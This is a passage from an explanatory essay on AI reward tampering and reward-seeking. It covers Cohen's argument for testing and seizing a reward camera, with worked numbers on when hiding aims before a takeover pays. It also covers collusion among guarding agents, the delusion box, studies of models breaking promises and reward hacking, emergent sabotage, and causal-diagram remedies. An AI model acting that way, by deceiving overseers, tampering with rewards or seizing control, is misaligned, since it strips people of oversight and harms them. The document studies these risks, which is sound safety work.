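If the first four hold, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal model. The last two concern what it does afterwards.

To support the assumption that an advanced agent forms hypotheses, Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent must use its first few attempts at each game to guess what earns points and test those guesses. Many valuable jobs similarly require a worker to learn along the way what counts as success. Some narrow jobs don't, and Cohen accepts that a policy could do those well without such reasoning.

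Rational planning is not inevitable either. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, and he thinks it might be safe for that reason. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that weigh the value of information, unless their designers make a special effort to prevent it.

### What a test is worth

The second and fourth assumptions are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that an agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 a step by honest work, so that never testing brings 600. A test takes five steps and earns nothing. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then intervene and collect 1 at each of the remaining 995 steps. If the distal model is true, the agent returns to work and collects 0.6 × 995 = 597. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the proximal model. The expected return from testing is

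$$995p + 597(1-p) = 597 + 398p,$$

which exceeds 600 once $p$ is above $3/398$, or about 0.0075. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that its reward depends on the box would still run the test.

The threshold is low because the agent can go back to work after covering the box. If it had to choose permanently between honest work and covering the box, and covering the box earned nothing under the distal model, it would cover the box only if $p$ were above 0.6.

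For a horizon of $N$ steps, a test of $k$ steps and an honest reward of $r$ a step, testing pays when

$$p > \frac{k\,r}{(N-k)(1-r)}.$$

With the same test and the same honest reward as before, the threshold depends on the horizon like this:

| Steps left | Testing pays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | never |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 |
| 100,000 | 0.000075 |

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead has no reason to experiment, which is why some designers propose short horizons as a safeguard. An agent that already earns high reward by doing its task as intended also has less to gain from experimenting. If it earns 0.99 reward per step over 1,000 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.5.

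These figures assume that nobody minds the test. If operators might notice it and switch the agent off for good, an agent with $p = 0.5$ would still accept a shutdown risk of up to about 25 per cent, but one with $p = 0.01$ would accept at most about one in 600. Close monitoring can therefore deter an agent with only a faint suspicion from running the test. It does not help if the agent gets the evidence without running a test, for example if a technician leaves a sheet of paper over the display and the agent later learns what the box was showing.

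### From a tampered reward to a fight over resources

An agent that has adopted the proximal model looks for the policy that keeps a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. It could tape a sheet of paper with a 1 on it over the lens, but this would work only until the operators noticed that the agent had stopped doing its task and switched it off. As in the diamond grid, the agent would get more reward if it could prevent them from switching it off.

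The Conversation mentions asteroids and cosmic rays as other dangers to the camera, and points out that an agent can always use more energy to reduce such risks. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that can raise its chance of a million years of maximal reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. If failure would leave it with no reward, the improvement is worth 0.9 years of reward. Few people would use a planet's resources for that, but the agent already receives the maximum reward at every step, so it has nothing else to use them for. It also has no reason to save energy unless its designers made the reward penalise energy use. It would want all the usable energy on Earth for what Cohen and Hutter call a "fortress" around the camera, and people need some of that energy to grow food. As in the budget example, the agent uses up something that its reward leaves out. The magic box left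 nothing out, so here the omission appears only when the agent stops caring about the box.

Cohen grants that an agent that believed the distal model might also seek power, but says it would use that power to make the world better, because the box measures how good the world is. If the reward came from a more ordinary source, such as a person reporting how satisfied they are, an agent that cared about the person's satisfaction would have to consider that they might dislike a takeover. An agent that believed the proximal model would lack this restraint, because the person's opinion would matter to it only as far as it affected the signal.

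Cohen doubts that other AI systems would help guard against such an agent if they were reward-maximisers of the same kind. A much more advanced agent could offer its guards secure, maximal reward forever in return for not raising the alarm, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could share the work of protecting their rewards, since the same defence against comets would protect both. Designers might instead reward one agent for thwarting another, but Cohen expects that balance to last only until one gains an advantage. These arguments assume that the guards are willing to tamper, so they do not apply to guards with a different kind of objective.

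The final step depends heavily on the assumptions that a takeover is possible and that the agent would win. When the interviewer objected that powerful groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is very hard. The reasoning about boxes and cameras does not support either assumption. Both are judgments about agents that nobody has built, and someone who rejects them can accept the argument up to the test and still expect no catastrophe.

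### Good behaviour before a takeover

An agent that tampers with its reward while its operators can still switch it off risks being shut down, so it does better to behave as they want until it is strong enough to stop them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such an agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but a grown grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish from the trainer.

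With the earlier numbers, the agent can gain a lot by waiting before it attempts a takeover. Suppose that it has 1,000 steps left, that a successful takeover brings a reward of 1 per step from then on, and that the operators switch the agent off after a failed one. An attempt now with a 70 per cent chance of success has an expected return of 700, compared with 600 from honest work. If the agent instead works honestly for 200 steps, during which the operators see faultless work, and then makes an attempt with a 99 per cent chance of success, its expected return is 120 + 792 = 912.

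Bengio and colleagues therefore expect such an agent to hide its aims and gather power until it has a workable plan. They also think it could learn what tampering would achieve without trying the experiment with the sheet of paper. An agent that understood how reinforcement learning runs on a computer might conclude from its training that every past success had ended with a high value in a certain memory location. They call this the uniquely correct way to generalise from the rewards. It correctly predicts where reward comes from, but it changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent chooses its actions to get reward, and training may or may not produce such an agent.

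Cohen also doubts that somewhat weaker agents would cause smaller disasters of the same kind, because an agent that cannot succeed has nothing to gain from trying. This makes the argument hard to test, since today's agents would be expected to behave well whether it is right or wrong. Clumsy attempts to tamper with the reward signal would be more informative, because they would show that an agent cares about the signal but misjudges its chances of success.

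### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They studied idealised agents modelled on AIXI and gave each one a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before it receives them. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also sends the delusion box a program that converts the world's real output into the agent's observation. The first program leaves that output unchanged.

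A reinforcement-learning agent can program the delusion box to deliver a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P \times 1$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P) \times 1$, since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

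$$P > P\bar{r} + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

For $\bar{r} = 0.6$ this threshold is about 0.71, far higher than the 0.0075 for the sheet of paper, because Ring and Orseau make conservative assumptions. They assume that a failed attempt to use the delusion box earns no reward and that honest work earns the maximum reward in any world without a box. They also ignore the option of testing the box briefly. A real agent of this kind could start trying to use the box well below this threshold.

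They also examined three other agents. One pursues a goal that it recognises from its observations, and it uses the delusion box to show itself the observations that count as success. Another tries to predict its inputs, and it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, mostly leaves the box alone, because nothing it programs the box to display can teach it about the world outside. Tampering is thus a danger for many objectives that depend only on an agent's inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses this by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead.

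In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In one special case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The unmodified agent uses the delusion box to get a reward of 1 at every step. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact, so maximising reward is the same as maximising survival. In this case, tampering leads to self-protection, because an agent that can always give itself full reward only has to plan for keeping it. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with supporting arguments rather than as theorems, and this one concerns an agent that already knows its environment perfectly.

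According to LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued even earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Cohen and colleagues add an explanation of how an agent comes to value the signal. Ring and Orseau's agent values it by definition, whereas the agent with the camera starts out unsure whether its reward is about the signal or the world, and settles on the signal because the evidence can only support that answer.

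### Where the argument can fail

Cohen gives a chess program as an example of an agent that escapes the argument. Its distal model, that winning earns reward, is very simple. To form the proximal model, the program would have to represent a planet with a computer on it, and a process in that computer that decides who has won. It would also have to design an experiment using only chess moves.

If hypotheses are weighted as in AIXI, so that each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, the threshold of 0.0075 means that testing is worthwhile only when the proximal model is at most about seven bits longer than the distal one. A chess program would need far more than seven bits to describe the Earth. But an agent that looks after a company's computers already has to represent cameras, networks and memory, so the proximal model adds little to its description of the world. A longer horizon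 raises the limit by only about one bit for every doubling. With a billion steps left, the limit is about 27 bits.

This suggests giving the agent such a strong prior for the distal model that it never runs the test. A penalty of 100 bits on the proximal model would be enough for any horizon up to roughly $10^{31}$ steps. Strong priors can prevent experiments. Aslanides simulated an agent that began nearly certain that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It stayed in its corner for the whole run, losing 1 point a step, although there were no traps.

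The bias would be difficult to aim. Designers would have to penalise every version of the proximal model, whether it concerns the camera, the wire or the memory, in a system that forms its own concepts. The bias could also favour the wrong goal. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had settled firmly on the wrong goal. Cohen adds that when an agent's experience cannot separate two hypotheses, it will perform worse if it becomes certain of the wrong one. He considers the remedy worth investigating, and his argument does not show that it must fail.

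Another suggestion is to teach the agent the difference by covering the box a few times during training and pressing a button to mark the resulting rewards as false. The distal model easily fits this data, but so does an amended proximal model in which the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. When a sheet of paper covers the box and nobody presses the button, the amended model correctly predicts a reward of 1. The designers have only made the proximal model slightly more complicated. Cohen thinks that many such complications might together make the proximal model too unlikely for the agent to consider, and would like people to study this. However, each marking device is also another part of the reward process for the agent to control.

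The interviewers also asked why the agent would take control when it could change a line of its own code and be content. In the 1,000-step example, suppose the agent sets the memory cell that holds its reward to 1, and the operators notice after 50 steps and switch it off. It gets a total reward of 50, compared with 600 for honest work, so changing the cell yields more only if it goes undetected for more than 600 steps. Cohen says the agent might well alter the cell, but it would also have to stop people from changing it back. Erasing its memory of low rewards would not help, because no hypothesis that fits its experience implies that forgetting brings more reward.

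One interviewer was not persuaded and still expected the easy hack to come first. That seems right for an agent that plans badly or cares little about the future, and catching such an agent would give operators a useful warning. It is less plausible for an agent that compares whole futures before acting. The altered reward would not impair that agent's thinking either. Ring and Orseau note that their reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a person on drugs, can still reason and still receives information about the world.

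In one simulation, an agent did tamper with its reward and then stop. Aslanides built a grid with a special tile that replaced every later reward with the largest number the software could handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for ordinary reward until the tile was within six steps, then went straight to it and stopped doing anything useful. However, nobody in that grid could switch the agent off or restore its sensors, so it had no threat to defend against.

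## Whether training produces models that seek reward

The agent with the camera takes control of its reward because it compares possible futures by how much reward they contain. Developers don't program language models to do this, but researchers have begun to test whether training leads them to do it anyway.

### What reward reinforces

Turner's case against expecting reward-seekers rests on the example of the rubbish-collecting robot, whose training strengthened thoughts about rubbish and not about reward. One objection is that an early robot might happen to think about reward as well. Turner replied in 2022 that a robot trained in a blue room might equally happen to think of its work as a way to get blue walls. Nobody worries about that, and Turner saw no reason to treat thoughts about reward differently.

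The argument also applies to a robot that understands the button. If it already cares about clearing up rubbish, it can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it and lead it to neglect the rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason, because they care about things such as their dogs and would stop looking after them. But a robot that presses the button by accident early in training will press it more often afterwards, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

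Turner expects intelligent agents to have some interest in reward, as many people have in pleasure, but not to make it their main goal. Turner therefore disagrees with Cohen and colleagues about an early step in their argument. Their agent runs the experiment with the sheet of paper because it wants reward and is unsure where it comes from, but Turner's robot never wanted reward and so has no reason to run it.

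### Planners, and models that have read about graders

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its scores without building a model of the environment. A model-based planner learns to predict the results of its actions, including reward, and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it aims at reward from the start. AIXI is the extreme case, and Turner agrees that it would seize its reward channel. Turner thinks that whether other agents seek reward probably depends on how much of their computation consists of search while they are running.

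An AI that plans far ahead to maximise its reward doesn't necessarily tamper with how that reward is calculated. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, imagines an AI fitness coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. A planner that treats the reward calculation as part of the world could overwrite the result. One that takes the calculation as given could force the user to exercise forever. That would also be a bad outcome, and it would still be reward hacking even though the planner left the calculation alone.

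Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument. They are pretrained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and reward models before reinforcement learning starts, so they can have thoughts about reward in the first training episode, and reward can strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded this in 2025, adding that the 2022 reply had overlooked what pretraining makes possible and that settling the question requires evidence.

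Reasoning about reward may have an advantage when developers train one model on thousands of different tasks. Checking for missing brackets helps with some of those tasks, but working out what the grader will check and then doing it could help with nearly all of them. Turner accepted in 2022 that a broad curriculum might favour such reasoning, but pointed out that training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves.

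### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* turns this dispute into a small mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. For each training environment, let

- $q$ be the probability that the model reasons about reward,
- $a$ its expected reward when it does, and
- $b$ its expected reward when it does not, which the essay calls its local skill.

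The overall expected reward is $J = qa + (1-q)b$, and training adjusts all three quantities to raise it. The equations are simplest in log-odds: $x = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, with $y$ and $z$ defined in the same way from $a$ and $b$. If each log-odds moves uphill on $J$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\, q(1-q)(a-b), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\, q\, a(1-a), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\, (1-q)\, b(1-b).$$

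The constants $\alpha$, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity can change. In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more than local skill. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Both skills can reach 1, so a model can in principle get a perfect score without ever thinking about reward.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant in two ways. It may get more reward from the start and spread, provided local skill does not catch up too quickly. Or it may start with no advantage but improve fast enough to gain one soon.

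When training uses many environments, the essay's model includes transfer between them. Reasoning about reward in one environment makes it more likely in others, especially similar ones, and skills carry over in the same way. A habit that is rare at first can therefore be reinforced a little in each of many environments. In the model, for any starting probability of reward-seeking, there is a number of environments beyond which reward-seeking takes over. On a log-log plot, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

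A rough calculation shows where such a line can come from. While $q$ is small, the first equation gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx \alpha_x q^2 (a-b), \quad \text{and so} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\!\left(\frac{1}{q}\right) \approx -\alpha_x (a-b).$$

The quantity $1/q$ falls only as long as $a$ is larger than $b$, so each environment can lower it by a limited amount before local skill catches up. Suppose that this amount is 4, that reasoning about reward carries over between any two environments at a tenth of full strength, and that local skills do not carry over at all. Then $N$ environments together lower $1/q$ by about $4(1 + 0.1(N-1))$, and reward-seeking takes over roughly when this reaches the starting value of $1/q$:

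| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many environments. With identical environments, this result depends on some behaviours transferring between them better than others. If all behaviours transferred equally well, adding environments would speed up the process without changing which behaviour prevails. In the essay's simulations of environments that differ from one another, reward-seeking still rises with diversity if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

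Both conditions are open to question. One commenter suggests that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, because knowing what a grader checks does not help much if the model cannot write the program. If so, training would gain more from improving that skill directly. Commenters also point out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning carry over to many tasks, so diverse training favours many harmless abilities as well as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that improving at a task in one mode does not improve performance in the other. It proposes testing the equations on small language models whose starting skills researchers can set.

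Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, applies similar reasoning more generally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a feature of a model, or trait, more or less common. Reasoning about reward is one such trait. The most familiar pressure is selection. If attempts that show a trait earn an average reward of 0.7 and the rest earn 0.5, training will tend to make the trait more common, even if the trait didn't cause the extra reward. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

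Training can also strengthen a trait that doesn't increase reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of doing a task that bring the same reward, such as writing a program while happy or while distressed. In its simulations, training can amplify whichever way the model initially favoured. A model that starts reinforcement learning with a slight tendency to think about graders could therefore finish with a strong one, even if thinking about graders doesn't help it get reward.

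### Reward-seekers and their relatives

Since a reward-seeker may do exactly what its designers want, and a model can cheat without any thought of its grader, reward-seeking and reward hacking are separate properties. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Hacks its reward | Does not hack its reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks reward** | Hard-codes the answers to a program's tests after concluding that this will score higher | Considers hard-coding the answers, but refrains because a grader would probably notice |
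| **Does not seek reward** | The game-playing boat that circles for points and has no concept of a reward | Solves the task as asked, without thinking about scores |

The model in the top right cell is the worrying one for anyone who relies on tests. It behaves well as long as it believes a competent grader is watching, so its good behaviour is not evidence of how it will act when it believes otherwise.

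What the model would do then depends on why it wants a good grade. A *terminal reward-seeker* values the grade for its own sake. An *instrumental reward-seeker* wants a good grade because the grade protects something else, for instance by keeping developers from changing the model's goals. When competent graders are present, the two act alike.

A terminal reward-seeker always cares about its grades, so developers could keep influencing it through reward, as long as they control the reward more securely than the model could. But it may exploit weak graders and, if it gets the chance, take over the grading process. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy its graders once they can no longer affect what it cares about, and its past behaviour may give no warning of this.

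Instrumental reward-seeking requires a model to think about how its behaviour in training will affect later versions of itself. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found such reasoning in transcripts of standard tests that did not mention training and were not designed to elicit it. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely later. It seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to protect them.

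Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several targets that training might favour. A *fitness-seeker* is a model that pursues something closely tied to whether its own behaviour gets selected, such as the reward for a whole episode, the strengthening of each action, or being chosen for deployment. All of these are simple goals that would do very well in training, and Redwood Research sees no special reason to expect the first over the others.

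Which safeguards work depends partly on what the model wants. A model that wants only a high score on its current task has little reason to help other copies of itself or to plan for next year. A model that wants developers to deploy it has a reason to hide its faults in every safety test, even one that carries no reward, and may still be pursuing the same goal months later. Redwood Research stresses that fitness-seekers of either kind are far from certain to appear, because developers can change training so that models with the intended goals score about as well.

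### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeker can look just like a model that wants to help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* separates the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. If the model's behaviour follows the new belief even though users or developers want something else, it is to that extent a reward-seeker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarised their work in the post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

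A capable model may suspect a trick if the prompt states the new belief. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained the model further on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each imaginary world. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model might have just copied such examples.

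Teaching a model a single new belief turned out to be too ambiguous a test of whether it seeks reward. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain programming style and adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like that style too. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of EU law, and adopted the style.

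Højmark and colleagues therefore put the grader in conflict with another authority and trained two copies of the same model. The first copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite, and the second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

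The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities, 100 percentage points for one that always obeys the grader, and −100 for one that always obeys the other authority.

To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which authority each version had learned to please.

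They then measured several checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The first features were style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. The run seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

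A further test concerned honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot complete its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the opposite. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
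|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion made little difference. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it break its promise less often, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task done at all costs. The model often made this choice explicit in its reasoning. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents, possibly because both sets drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap between the effects of the two sets also grew from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

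The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for one choice of programming style was 33 points without that training and 86 with it. Programming style has nothing to do with cheating, so this result suggests that learning to cheat made the model attend to its grader more generally. The gap rose much less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had judged to have absorbed the hacking habit less strongly.

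### How far the result extends

The o3 checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that the released o3 received. Later training might reduce the grader gap, or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty while leaving its interest in graders intact. The experiment does not show which would happen. It also cannot separate terminal from instrumental reward-seekers, since both respond to beliefs about the grader.

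The researchers chose coding tasks partly because they expected the effect to be strongest there, and they limit their claims to the tasks they tested. The upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. In some environments the models rarely recalled the new beliefs, which could hide an effect. The team matched the two sets of documents for length, variety and tone, but some unnoticed difference could still have favoured the grader.

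An independent attempt to replicate the finding, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, and a null result on one model does not overturn a result on another, but it does count against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces reward-seekers. Two days later, Meinke, a member of the team behind the o3 experiment, wrote that models now turn into reward-seekers fairly reliably, which is a stronger claim than the contrastive experiments support.

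*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* collects developers' own records, which provide some of the support for Meinke's view. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and fitted their output to it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model represented more and less hackable environments differently, and that interfering with its representation of the grader lowered its training reward. A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness, but the last result shows that Fable 5's awareness was helping it earn reward.

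### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways, so developers can't treat reward hacking as only a quality problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic used in production. The model learned to cheat. It also pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself, although the training had never rewarded any of these behaviors.

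Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from the model learning to do what it understood to be forbidden.

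Højmark and colleagues offer the related explanation that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate targets. Inoculation prompting narrows the gap between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards. Redwood Research uses it as its example of how a model with the intended goals could score nearly as well as a fitness-seeker. Højmark and colleagues, however, describe it as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects outside training.

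These findings make it harder to decide what to train. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) distinguishes training that targets a model's actions from training that targets its motivations, and warns that nobody can yet predict the effects of the second kind well. Punishing a reward-seeking model for hard-coding test answers may change only its beliefs about which answers graders punish. It would then stop cheating only where it expected a grader to look.

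A model can tamper with its reward without wanting reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) had two small open models grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, the models gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries, where quality is hard to define precisely. When the grade no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank. On Turner's account, training strengthened the habit of awarding high grades because doing so came just before reward, so the models could have learned it without wanting anything. Separating grades from reward works against such a habit, but it might not work against a model that inflates its grades to influence its developers' decisions.

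The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation that August found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how they were being scored. Meinke cites the incident as an example of how reward-seeking generalises. Training had surely never rewarded a break-in at Hugging Face, so the agents cannot have been repeating a previously rewarded hack. More plausibly, they worked out for themselves that the break-in would help them score well. The incident does not settle whether they valued the score for its own sake, because an agent with some other goal that depended on passing the evaluation would have had the same reason to find out how the scoring worked.

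## Objectives that remove the reason to tamper

An agent that plans to maximise the reward it observes has a reason to take control of the process that produces that reward. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the process to keep working as agents improve, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They instead look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however well it plans.

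### Reading incentives off a diagram

To check whether an objective removes the agent's reason to tamper, researchers draw a causal influence diagram. It has one kind of node for the agent's decisions, another for the quantities the agent maximises, and a third for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node may affect the second.

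Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks in two ways:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{user's opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The second path may give the system a reason to manipulate the user. For instance, it might provoke strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. No path from the posts to the reward would then pass through the user's opinions, so the system would gain nothing by changing them.

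The general rule concerns a decision $D$, some variable $X$ and the agent's utility $U$. Suppose the agent could use $D$ to influence $X$ without affecting anything else. If that choice would change its expected utility, it has an instrumental goal to control $X$. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram is compatible with such a goal if and only if it contains a path

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U.$$

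The agent cannot affect $X$ if the first half of the path is missing, and $X$ makes no difference to the agent's utility if the second half is missing. The goal is impossible in either case, whatever the numerical values are.

A path means only that $X$ matters for some choice of numbers. The real numbers may be different, so the goal may not exist. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path through the reward function is still there. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same kind of path is necessary for an agent to bring about an outcome intentionally.

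Showing that an agent would tamper requires specifying the whole decision problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies one in which the agent can take an action that fixes every later reward at a high value, and proves that this action beats every plan without tampering.

Diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is, and a missing arrow can make a dangerous design look safe. An agent with no instrumental goal for $X$ may still change $X$ as a side effect of doing something else.

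If a variable $X$ affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence $X$ is to learn more from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of an agent concerned with a user's physical activity. The agent has an incentive to improve the firmware in the user's activity tracker because it would then get better information, whereas it has a direct incentive to influence the activity itself.

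### A grid with a changeable reward

Everitt and colleagues test their designs on a modified version of the grid of rocks and diamonds. It contains a user and two special tiles, and the observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter $\Theta$ is either −1 or +1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks. The user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both parameters if the agent passes through the user's cell. These are the rewards per step:

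| Goal area holds | Initial function | After the user's correction | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, the value in the last column is at least as high as the others. A standard agent, which maximises the sum of the rewards it will observe, therefore uses the tiles to set both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The diagram has two paths from the agent's action to the reward. One runs through the positions of the objects, which is how the designers want the agent to earn reward, and the other runs through $\Theta$.

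### Judging the future by the current reward

According to Everitt and colleagues, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the two objectives are

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

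The agent cannot influence $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k$ is set before the agent acts. But at the next step the agent will judge by $\Theta_{k+1}$, which may be different, so it may abandon the plan it just made. The agent's behaviour in the grid depends on whether it takes this into account.

Take an episode of twenty steps and suppose that the agent can deliver an object in eight moves by going past the user, or in ten by going round. If it goes past, the user corrects its reward function and it delivers a diamond, which its initial function scores at −1 for each of the twelve remaining steps. The initial function gives these returns:

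| Route | Agent that plans for the change | Agent that ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Past the user | −12 | 12 |
| Round the user | 10 | 10 |

The agent that plans for the change avoids the user and gathers rocks. It also leaves the tiles alone, because changing its reward function would stop its future self from pursuing its present goal. The agent that ignores the change plans as if it would always want rocks. It takes the shorter route, receives the correction on the way, and gathers diamonds from then on.

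These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function, and each can fail:

- *Private*: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- *Uninformative*: the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. If it does, an agent that plans for changes may alter it to see how the user reacts.
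- *State-based*: the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time. A function that paid extra for being left in place would violate this.

Under all three assumptions, the agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have only one instrumental goal for that function, which is to preserve it. The agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal for the function, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions.

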